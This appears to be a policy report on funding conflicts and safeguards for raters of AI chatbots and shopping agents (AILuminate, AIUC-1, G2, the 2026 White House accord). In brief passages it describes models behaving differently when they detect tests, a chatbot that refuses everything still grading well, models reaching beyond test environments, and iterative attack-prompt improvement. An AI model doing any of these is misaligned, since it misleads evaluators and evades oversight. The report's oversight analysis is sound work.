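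These rules still depend heavily on the developers. MLCommons enforces them partly through periodic declarations from developers. When it tests a model through the developer's own servers, it has to trust the developer not to keep the secret prompts. The licence on the practice prompts prohibits training on them, but MLCommons hasn't adopted signed agreements with developers to that effect. It also describes one of its practice tests as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment" of a system to the benchmark. Fixing the faults that a practice test reveals is different from memorising the prompts, but it is hard to enforce that distinction.

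MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also make independent checks harder. They forbid anyone to publish results from any version of the test except the official ones. This stops a maker from advertising a lucky practice score, but it also applies to an outside researcher who wants to publish a backcheck using the demonstration prompts, even though those prompts have an open licence. The guidelines also forbid comparing an AILuminate grade with a result from another benchmark, which a sceptical buyer would want to see.

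Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The working group held no public comment period before it settled the standard. The test covers only a single question and answer, so it misses harm that develops over a longer conversation, and it leaves out expert attackers. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. A good grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot resists a determined attacker. A chatbot that refused every request could also be graded Excellent, because the test doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons accepts this is possible but considers it an outlier.

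### Whether the grades are meant for consumers

MLCommons says that AILuminate helps to inform "purchasers and consumers", and anyone can look up the grades. But Ghosh and colleagues name only three main audiences: companies that develop models, companies that build them into products, and standards bodies and policymakers. They also list ways the test could mislead people, with possible remedies. One remedy for misinterpretation of the grades is to "publicly disclaim the benchmark as a tool for consumers".

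The grades fit consumers' needs poorly in other ways too. Nine of the 15 English entries are versions that developers use through a programming interface, and the app on a shopper's phone may have different instructions and filters. Under MLCommons' rules, a graded model with new built-in instructions counts as untested. The test also doesn't cover shopping, so an agent that bought the sponsored television at twice the price of an identical one would probably break none of the 12 rules.

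### Whether anyone counts funding as a risk

The published list of ways the test could mislead people has about 50 entries and records which remedies MLCommons has adopted for each. The entries include leaked prompts, translation errors, evaluators that make more mistakes on some systems than on others, and readers who skip the disclaimers. None concerns sponsors' money, the makeup of the board, or makers who ask for their results to be left out. Every entry is marked as affirmed by "Peter and Kurt", so MLCommons' own people vouched for its safeguards.

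*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of register into a scoring system for benchmarks called BenchRisk. It covers 57 failure modes and 196 remedies. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and is treated as certain to happen unless the benchmark has a remedy for it. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate doesn't let developers run its test on demand. In BenchRisk's scoring, this restriction cuts the likelihood of the failure by an estimated 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns AILuminate 0.56 points.

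McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test used in competitions, with 61. No other benchmark averaged above 51. AILuminate's lead was greatest on longevity, a measure of how long a test stays useful before models learn its answers, where it scored 75 and most of the others scored 11 or less.

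BenchRisk has its own conflict of interest, which its authors partly disclose. At least six of its 11 authors, including McGregor, also wrote the AILuminate paper. They flagged the three benchmarks that shared authors with BenchRisk. The makers of three benchmarks entered their own scores, which the BenchRisk authors then confirmed. The researchers scored the others from public documents, which tends to understate what a benchmark's makers have done. BenchRisk also grew out of the MLCommons working groups, so its first list of remedies came from fixes those groups had considered. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the earliest benchmarks on the list. The two flagged benchmarks other than AILuminate scored only 49 and 41, so shared authorship didn't guarantee a high score.

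None of the failure modes that McGregor and colleagues name concerns a rater's funding or governance, so a benchmark could score 100 even if a single company paid for all of it. They adapted their method from information security, where risk assessments look for "threats", and replaced that term with "failure modes" partly to avoid presuming that anyone is acting in bad faith. They also assume that benchmark organisations will describe their own practices faithfully, and they don't require evidence. They come closest to discussing funding in an example of how a safeguard might lapse, in which an organisation shares its test data with "a paying partner".

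### The Global Assurance Program

In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition that includes Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. It has three parts. A testing service will let developers run private practice tests while they adjust a model, before an official test. A risk label will summarise the official results for managers, purchasing departments and other non-specialists. A common framework will help adapt the tests to other languages, regions and industries.

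The program addresses a weakness in existing certificates, because a label based on test results would at least describe the product. MLCommons points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for a company's procedures but includes no measurements that would show whether a model performs acceptably. Responsible Care's certificates had the same weakness.

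The announcement leaves open the most important questions about conflicts of interest. It doesn't set out fees, name an outside laboratory or promise that anyone will recheck the results. Developers are the testing service's customers, so they will probably pay for it, which would make this a vendor-pays model run by their own association. The same service would help a developer improve its model and then grade that model, as NowSecure does with Android apps. These arrangements may still change, because MLCommons describes the label as an aim.

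The backers would benefit in different ways. Google and Microsoft make systems that AILuminate has graded. KPMG sells formal assurance on AI systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. A widely accepted label could make that work easier to sell. Because KPMG would gain most from a label that clients trusted, it might be a useful check on the makers, unless its clients mainly wanted to pass quickly.

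The announcement also contains no plan for consumer AI agents. A separate MLCommons group is developing a reliability standard for agents. MLCommons had earlier promised to announce a timeline for agent testing in 2025. Its May 2026 overview described the group's work as design principles, publications and demonstrations.

### MLCommons' case for a consortium

MLCommons addresses conflicts of interest by saying that its directors and officers have a legal duty to serve its mission, that it defines its tests through an open process and that several outside companies write the prompts. It also sees little long-term incentive to cheat, because the industry broadly agrees that AI systems should be safe.

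The outside prompt writers are a real safeguard because no graded company controls the questions. The other arguments are weaker. The directors owe their duty to MLCommons and its mission of accelerating beneficial AI, not to the people who read the grades. Moore and colleagues found that the auditors they studied favoured their clients despite a duty to be impartial. Makers do gain from a better grade. The messaging guidelines include a sample sentence for companies advertising a "Very Good".

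The more persuasive argument is about resources. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a consortium can maintain a test for longer, and with more money, than academics can alone. McGregor and colleagues offer some support for this in BenchRisk, noting that academics have strong incentives to publish their test data, which lets models learn the answers, while AILuminate had a business reason to keep its prompts secret. MLCommons also cites its experience running industry benchmarks and the support of the companies involved. A university group might struggle to get Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a definition of a harmful answer.

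None of this requires the makers' association to control every stage. The argument about insiders' access is weak here, because AILuminate only sends each chatbot questions and evaluates the answers, so makers don't have to hand over any code. An outside body with the same prompts and evaluators could run the official test, choose the reference system and decide whether a maker may withdraw, while the working group kept writing the standard. Some makers might refuse to deal with such a body, but some already refuse to deal with MLCommons, as its opt-out list shows.

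## Who rates AI agents in 2026 and who funds them

AILuminate covers chatbots, and MLCommons is still working on a test for agents. Most raters that already grade agents are private companies whose ratings are meant for businesses that buy agents, rather than people who shop with them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, has the most developed scheme.

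### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, covers more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

The maker first decides which of its agents to certify and picks an audit firm that AIUC has approved. The security executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. Many of the tests are attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the agent will read. The certificate lasts a year, AIUC retests the agent every three months, and a certified company can buy insurance against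 the agent's mistakes.

Accounts differ on who runs the tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, says the auditor is responsible for them. If so, the maker chooses who tests its product as well as who checks its paperwork.

AIUC-1 has two advantages over the certificates for chemical companies and the SOC 2 reports described earlier. It tests what the agent does as well as whether its maker has the right procedures, and its quarterly retests suit a product that changes every few months. Its test library has more than 5,000 scenarios, although Mindgard notes that many are variations on the same kind of attack.

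The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agents had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests. The announcement doesn't include the number of tests the agent failed. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because an agent that fails one test in 300 on average would have about a 5% chance of passing all 900. If the tests were spread evenly over five kinds of fault, an agent that fails one in 60 tests of a given kind would have about the same chance of passing every test of that kind.

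The certificate may also cover less than a buyer expects. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the maker decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. A retailer could certify the agent that answers delivery questions and leave out the one that recommends televisions. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society.

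### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, according to Zeltser, who compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies that issuers paid before 2008.

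AIUC's role as accreditor is the most unusual of these, because an accreditor is normally separate from the body that issues the certificates. The audit firm Sensiba is accredited by ANAB, an outside body, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and has provisional approval from AIUC itself to audit against AIUC-1. ANAB can drop a careless auditor without hurting sales of ISO/IEC 42001, which it doesn't own, but if AIUC drops one, it casts doubt on certificates that AIUC has issued and may have insured.

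The auditors also have a funding tie to the makers, who choose them. Zeltser argues that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved, says it has no conflicts of interest because it works only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That policy keeps it from judging controls it helped design, but it still has a reason to seek repeat business.

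Makers can also be members of the consortium that helped AIUC develop the standard. The consortium now has more than 250 security leaders from large companies, and KPMG joined it when it earned its certificate. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, said the certification also made possible "a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG. KPMG may therefore become AIUC's customer, adviser and business partner. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, gave technical advice on the standard and was the first company to earn the certificate, according to Mindgard.

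These ties are weaker than those of an association open only to makers. Most of the companies in the consortium probably buy more agents than they sell, and a bank's head of security has good reason to want a strict standard. But these buyers worry mainly about their own data and liability. Nobody in the consortium has an obvious reason to ask whether an agent picks the best television for a shopper.

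### Does the insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC's founders reply to critics that lax grading would cost them money, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, makes the same argument in proposing compulsory insurance for AI developers, since insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments.

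However, AIUC may have little of its own money at risk. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, a partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, possibly with a bonus if claims stay low. Mindgard sells testing to companies preparing for AIUC-1, so it has little reason to criticize the certificate.

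Suppose an agent has a fault with a 20% chance of causing a $1 million claim, and its maker would pay $50,000 for the certificate and $100,000 for the policy. A rater that sold its own insurance would keep both payments and pay any claim, so it would lose $50,000 on average by certifying the agent. A rater on commission would keep the $50,000 and 15% of the premium, and would lose a $100,000 yearly bonus if there was a claim, so it would gain $45,000 on average.

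| | Pays claims itself | Earns commission and a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Income from passing the agent | $150,000 | $65,000 |
| Average cost of the fault | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | Loses $50,000 | Gains $45,000 |

Both raters sell insurance on the agents they grade, but the first would fail the agent, while the second would make money by passing it.

This example leaves out AIUC's best defence, which is that its partner would notice. The partner would collect $85,000 from the policy and expect to pay out $200,000, so it has a strong reason to check AIUC's work and end the arrangement if claims mount up. If one claim were certain to end it, passing the faulty agent would be a mistake for AIUC whenever the partnership was worth more than $225,000. If a claim had only a one-in-ten chance of ending it, the partnership would have to be worth more than $2.25 million. The insurance therefore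 gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but the strength of that reason depends on how closely the partner watches. Other raters have the same kind of incentive, since they too could lose a valuable relationship.

### Which losses the insurance covers

Insurance can only discourage lax grading of faults that lead to claims. In InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, listed the risks that the certificate addresses as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), unauthorised actions, data leaks and security vulnerabilities. He described these as the risks that keep large companies from using agents, so the list is based on companies' losses rather than their customers'.

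Consumers would still benefit in some cases. If a shop's agent leaked thousands of customers' card numbers, the shop would probably have to compensate them and would claim on its insurance policy, so its insurer would want a strict test for leaks. The insurer would also care if the agent placed unapproved orders that the shop had to refund.

Other losses never reach an insurer. When a bank holds customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, as Wells Fargo does, nobody has a claim to pass on. The shopper who overpaid for the sponsored television probably won't complain. An insurer could pay no claims on that agent for years, and might even offer its maker a lower premium.

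In its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC agreed with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that AI in finance brings "conduct risk", which covers unfair treatment of customers. But an insurer has no financial reason to test for a risk unless somebody can make a claim. The insurance argument is therefore fairly strong for data leaks but weak for biased shopping advice.

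### Accountants, registers and review sites

The AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, has announced a joint offering with AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. The combination could make some abuses harder, because copying a paragraph from a template, as Delve's critics alleged auditors did, can't make an agent resist an attack. The agent's maker still pays for both, though, and accounting firms gain a new service to sell.

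The Cloud Security Alliance, a membership organisation for cloud security, has added AIUC-1 to its STAR Registry of companies' security credentials. AIUC credits the Alliance with helping to develop the standard, so the Alliance now publicises certificates for a standard it helped to develop. A register makes it easier to check that a certificate is genuine, but it can't show how many companies failed or which ones applied elsewhere after a poor result.

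G2, a site where business buyers review software, tests agents directly. *Agent Evaluations* describes how G2 sets up a simulated company for each kind of agent, with customers, orders and a written support policy, and connects the maker's live product to it. An agent earns points only for the tasks it passes. Testing the live product avoids a weakness in AILuminate, which graded many models without the instructions and filters that ordinary users get.

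G2 scores one of its four criteria by checking whether the required result happened, such as a refund going through. An AI model judges the other three, which are accuracy, relevance and compliance with policy. Using an AI judge leaves more room for bias, particularly if the company that makes it also supplies the model inside one of the agents.

Makers see their results before G2 publishes them. They can't change a score, but they can point out mistakes in the setup, which G2 fixes before rerunning the test. This is fair to a maker whose agent failed because G2 connected it badly. But makers have no reason to report mistakes that help their agents, such as giving them a tool that customers don't have. Suppose mistakes change the results of 8 tasks out of 100, half of them in the agent's favor. If the maker reports only the harmful ones, its final score will be 4 points higher than a correct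 setup would have produced.

G2's evaluations of AI agents are free during the programme's trial phase, but G2 plans to introduce paid ones. Makers would then pay for tests they request themselves. G2 keeps the results separate from its ordinary review scores, so a good result can't improve a maker's place in G2's reports. The ten categories include coding, recruiting, accounting and legal work, but none covers agents that shop for consumers.

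### The September 2026 White House accord

The largest AI companies agreed to outside audits on 29 September 2026. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

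1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no one announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text allows for later laws. Mark Zuckerberg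 of Meta called the accord a start.

Rivals can police one another only if they can see each other's faults and gain by pointing them out. Under the accord, the audit reports go to the audited company's own board, so Google wouldn't learn what OpenAI's auditor had found. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their standards, but that gives them a say in one another's rules, not evidence of one another's faults. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". Such cooperation may well help to spread good safety practices, but it also makes the companies less likely to expose each other.

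Some evidence also favours the companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. They reported these embarrassing failures without the accord, though outsiders cannot tell what share of such incidents they disclosed.

### What has followed the accord

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

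The six companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to these dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan and timetable for technical controls |
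| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls and, as an aim only, a meeting of the independent board committee |

The order of the deadlines gives the companies some control over the audits, because they can hire their auditors a month before they have to finish writing the standards that the auditors will check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could therefore meet in January with no audit results to discuss. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting.

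The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai, who runs Schellman, objects to this and to the lack of rules on who may carry out an assessment and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships and submit to outside checks of their work. These rules would favour established firms such as Schellman, but they would also stop companies from passing off a friendly consultant's review as an audit.

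The small number of potential clients will put pressure on auditors. Only six companies have signed the accord, so an auditor paid equally by all six would lose a sixth of its accord income if one left, and an auditor paid equally by two would lose half. An auditor that wants to be strict would need other sources of income.

People have also raised concerns about nonfinancial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that, before the accord, some outside evaluators came under attack for close links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Strong views on AI risk might make an evaluator too harsh, just as dependence on fees might make one too lenient. An association of AI makers could use the complaint about strong views to keep out evaluators it would rather not face, so each company's reasons for rejecting an evaluator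 matter as much as the evaluator's views.

Government testing would remove the funding tie, but it has political ties. The US government's centre for testing AI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November (*AP sources*, 2026), the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House had just praised the companies for policing themselves, so it would have some reason to dislike a harsh finding about one of them.

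The accord would do little for shoppers even if every audit were excellent, because its stated concerns are dangerous capabilities and models that break into computer systems, not what an agent buys.

### The raters side by side

| Question | AIUC-1 | G2's Agent Evaluations | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | AIUC, with a consortium of company security leaders | G2 | Each AI company, for its own controls |
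| Who tests? | AIUC, with an auditor that the maker picks | G2 | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who pays? | The maker | Nobody outside G2 during the trial; makers may pay later | The company |
| Who governs it? | AIUC, a company with private investors | G2 | The company's board committee, with a government task force looking on |
| Who gains from a pass? | The maker, the auditor and AIUC, which can then sell insurance | The maker, and G2 if satisfied makers pay for more tests | The company, and the auditor if it keeps the client |
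| Are failures public? | No public procedure for failures | G2 publishes scores after makers have reviewed them | Reports go to the board |
| Is it for consumers? | No | No | No |

None of the three matches AILuminate on failures, since MLCommons published its low grades and named companies that had no public grade.

Raters with weaker ties to makers do not yet meet consumers' need for ratings. Visa's benchmark covers shopping, but Visa wants people to pay through its own services. The closest thing to a consumer rating is the neutral service that Stanford and Consumer Reports plan in their Loyal Agents project. It would still need funding, and most of the answers to the questions in the table would depend on who funded it.

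Such a service need not cost so much that it has to rely on makers for money. If it tested 20 agents on 150 shopping tasks each, four times a year, it would have 12,000 results to check. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Writing good tasks and running the tests would add to the cost, and makers could still block the testers' accounts. But a consumer group, a foundation or a government agency could probably afford the testing, so a rater that takes makers' money can't easily claim that it had no alternative.

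## Safeguards for consumer ratings of AI agents

A rater that takes makers' money can still limit how much that money influences its ratings. Accountants, product testers and crash-test laboratories have tried many ways of doing this, and nearly all the evidence on such safeguards comes from those fields. Several safeguards need adapting for AI agents because, unlike with most products, the maker can change an agent overnight and usually runs it on its own servers.

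### Who pays the tester and who picks it

Makers can pay into a common fund that pays the testers, so a tester doesn't lose a fee by annoying the company it is testing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund for the largest AI developers. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would also choose the assessors.

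That would buy a lot of testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) very loosely estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a basic audit of a leading developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Staff are harder to find than money, since the specialist non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people on this work.

There is little evidence on how well a pool works alone. The Gujarat trial combined a pool with random assignment, backchecks and bonuses. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors, but they recommend none yet because so few have been tested.

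Makers that control a pool can also punish strict testers by shrinking the whole budget. Long payment commitments only partly reduce this threat. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a member's payments of $1 a year are worth $9 to the association today. If a departing member had to keep paying for three years, the association would lose $6.56 instead of $9, so nearly three-quarters of the threat would remain.

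Randomly assigning testers prevents ratings shopping, in which makers choose lenient testers. It costs little once several qualified testers exist, but makers can weaken it by asking for exceptions. Suppose one of three honest testers scores agents 5 points too high, one is right, and one scores them 5 points too low. Random assignment gives accurate scores on average. If every maker may reject one tester, for example on security grounds, each will reject the strict one, and scores will average 2.5 points too high.

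A scheme without a pool can limit how much of a tester's income comes from any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that there are enough leading AI developers for this to work. An auditor that worked for all six companies in the White House accord would have to earn at least 40% of its income elsewhere under a 10% limit, or at least 10% under a 15% limit.

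### How many grades to retest

Backchecks can catch both cheating and sincere bias. Suppose 10% of a scheme's grades are inflated and someone else retests 20 grades chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one inflated grade is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

This assumes that a retest always recognises an inflated grade. If it does so 70% of the time, the chance falls to 77%. A sample that covers much of a small scheme is more likely to include an inflated grade than the formula suggests. If the association of ten makers issued 40 grades a year and four were inflated, a random 20 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A clean result is weaker evidence, because even if 14% of a large scheme's grades were inflated, 20 retests would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

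A tester deciding whether to inflate a grade weighs the chance that the inflation will be caught. If the scheme retests one grade in five, as in Gujarat, and recognises inflation 70% of the time, that chance is 14%. In the starting case of the honesty condition, inflating a grade is profitable only if the chance is below 6.7%, so retesting one grade in five would be enough, provided that a tester who was caught really did lose its future business. For a tester with one big client, the threshold was 20%, so the scheme would have to retest about 29% of grades to deter it.

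The scheme must also set how big a gap between two testers' scores counts as a fault. If both testers run 150 tasks on an agent that passes 57% of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points by chance. With a limit of 15 points, an honest tester would be wrongly faulted less than once in 200 comparisons, and a tester that had added 20 points to the agent's score would be caught about four times in five.

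Each backcheck costs about as much as the original test. A maker can undermine one by updating its agent between the two tests, and a tester can by learning which grades the scheme will recheck. Unannounced retests within a few days make both harder.

### Votes, vetoes and unpublished failures

Recusal stops directors from voting on grades that affect their own companies. On a board of ten makers, that leaves nine directors who know that their own agents will be rated too. A majority of outside directors is a stronger safeguard. If makers held four of nine seats and the one under review stood aside, the other three would need to persuade two outsiders to win a vote. But members may choose outsiders who are sympathetic or who hope to work for them later. The evidence for voting limits is also discouraging. Hollywood's film-rating board was formally independent, but members' films still got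 milder ratings.

Rules on publication probably matter more because they determine what buyers see. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors of AI systems usually work under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer, and that developers can influence the scope, timing and publication of the results. Removing a developer's veto over publication from the contract helps, but assessors may still soften their findings because they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

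A maker could have a few days to point out factual errors in its grade, and the rater could publish the maker's reply beside the grade. The maker should not be able to approve the grade, which would come out on a fixed date. The rater should also check the setup of every task, including those the maker didn't dispute, to avoid the one-sided corrections that could raise scores at G2.

Publishing failures prevents a scheme from showing only successes. Publication costs little, but makers that expect a bad result may refuse to take part, or withdraw before the grade is final. Announcing each test before it begins makes a withdrawal visible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, as many scientists do. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which is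 established practice in other kinds of auditing.

### Other work, future jobs and accreditation

Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it overlooked signs of fraud. A ban on side business would prevent a laboratory from grading an agent after helping its maker fix the faults. However, makers would lose useful advice, and the laboratory would depend more on its testing fees. A laboratory could also evade the ban by selling the advice through a sister company.

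Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce the bias that can arise when testers move to or from the companies they rate. A tester who hopes to work for a maker next year may be gentle with it this year, and one who has just left may still feel loyal. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. Because experts are scarce, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, although many experts hold shares in private AI companies that they can't easily sell.

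Such rules can weaken on their way through a legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) follows a California bill on AI auditors that became law on 9 September 2026. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law includes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, and a general rule against interests that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. Industry associations opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but that does not show that they caused the change.

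Accreditors usually check product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. The standard requires a certifier to manage risks to its impartiality and bars it from making the products it certifies or advising their makers. But the certifier may still take fees from those makers, so accreditation is better at catching a badly run certifier than one that is slightly too generous.

Accreditation can also be too slow for software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which certification under the Common Criteria took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A maker that replaced its agent every three months would release two to four new versions in that time.

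### Disclosure and legal liability

Disclosure costs almost nothing, but Cain's experiments cast doubt on whether it protects shoppers who can't check a grade for themselves. It may help more if it changes what the tester does. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. A disclosure should state the share of the rater's income that comes from the maker and the limits of the test. Desai warns that an evaluator can agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers may mistake for a broader endorsement.

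Legal liability gives the rater something to lose besides its reputation. Suppose 5,000 shoppers each overpay by $200 because they relied on an inflated grade, and a court makes the rater pay them back. In the starting case, this $1 million bill would make inflating grades unprofitable once the chance of exposure reached 3.2%, rather than 6.7%. But few people would sue over $200, and a rater could try to avoid liability by issuing its grades through a company with no assets or by stating that nobody should rely on them.

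Liability may also make ratings less informative. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. Shoppers would learn little from such an audit about which agent is best. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established best practices.

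### Raters that get most of their money elsewhere

Several long-established product testers get most or all of their money from sources other than the companies they rate:

| Rater | Sources of income | How it gets products | A known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports (US) | Subscriptions, donations and grants; no advertising | Buys them as an ordinary customer | In 2007 it withdrew a report on infant car seats because its side-impact tests had been far more violent than it had stated |
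| Stiftung Warentest (Germany) | Sales of its test reports, and public money; no advertising | Buys them anonymously in shops | In 2014 a court barred it from claiming that the chocolate maker Ritter Sport had mislabelled a flavouring |
| Euro NCAP (Europe) | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers; car makers can pay for tests of their own models | Selects ordinary production cars | Stars from different years aren't comparable: the Fiat Punto earned five in 2005 and none in 2017 |
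| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (US) | Car insurers | Buys cars from dealers | Some makers strengthened only the side of the car that its test hit |

The mistaken ratings by Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest were both too harsh, and the errors came to light quickly because someone had the means and a reason to challenge them. Ritter Sport sued, and US safety regulators examined the car-seat tests. An undeserved A has no such challenger, because the maker is happy with it and its rivals may lack the data. Backchecks should therefore cover good grades as well as disputed ones.

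The insurers' crash tests show how makers respond to a fixed test. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and car makers improved their designs. When it later crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top marks for the driver's side, only one did as well on the passenger side. The original ratings were accurate, but buyers could easily have assumed the whole car was equally safe.

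Buying products anonymously stops a maker from sending the tester a specially prepared sample or giving them better service than other customers get. Most AI agents cost much less than cars, but they are much harder to buy anonymously.

### What changes when the product is an agent

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A maker of shopping agents could do the same more easily, because it sees the tester's account, payment card and every request. A model might also behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, for example because its training included many tasks that resemble benchmarks.

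Testers should use ordinary consumer accounts on the plan that most customers have. They could also run 150 tasks through an account the maker knows about and 150 similar tasks through accounts it doesn't. If the agent behaved the same way on both, the known account would score at least 11 percentage points higher only about 3% of the time. Makers' terms of service may forbid undisclosed accounts, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

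Every grade needs a date and a version, but the version can be hard to establish because makers don't always announce changes. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker models at busy times without telling evaluators, and have updated models in the middle of a test. A rater can run some tests at busy times and check for changes between full tests. For example, it could run 30 short tasks a day and compare each week's results with the previous month's. For an agent that usually passes 57% of the time, a 10-point fall would be about 2.6 standard deviations, which would be good grounds for a full retest.

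How much of the time a grade describes the agent on sale depends on when the rater tests. If a maker replaces its agent every three months, the figures are:

| Timing of tests | Share of the year in which the grade fits the current version |
|---|---|
| Once a year, at a random point | About one-eighth |
| Every three months, at a random point in each version's life | About half |
| Two weeks after each release | About five-sixths |

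AIUC-1's quarterly retests match the middle row unless AIUC times them to follow releases. A rater can also make a grade expire automatically when the agent changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits of AI developers, but note that there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new review. Makers would like to set that threshold themselves, so an outsider should set it.

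Raters need a separate check for whether sellers' commissions influence an agent's choices. They can find pairs of sellers that offer an identical product at the same price and with the same delivery terms, where only one seller pays the agent's maker. An agent that ignored commissions would choose the paying seller about half the time, and the probability that it would do so in 28 or more of 40 such choices is less than 1%. Raters can then use pairs in which the paying seller charges 2%, 5% or 10% more, to see how much extra the shopper pays. Makers would have to disclose which sellers pay them, so a maker could evade the check by hiding a commission.

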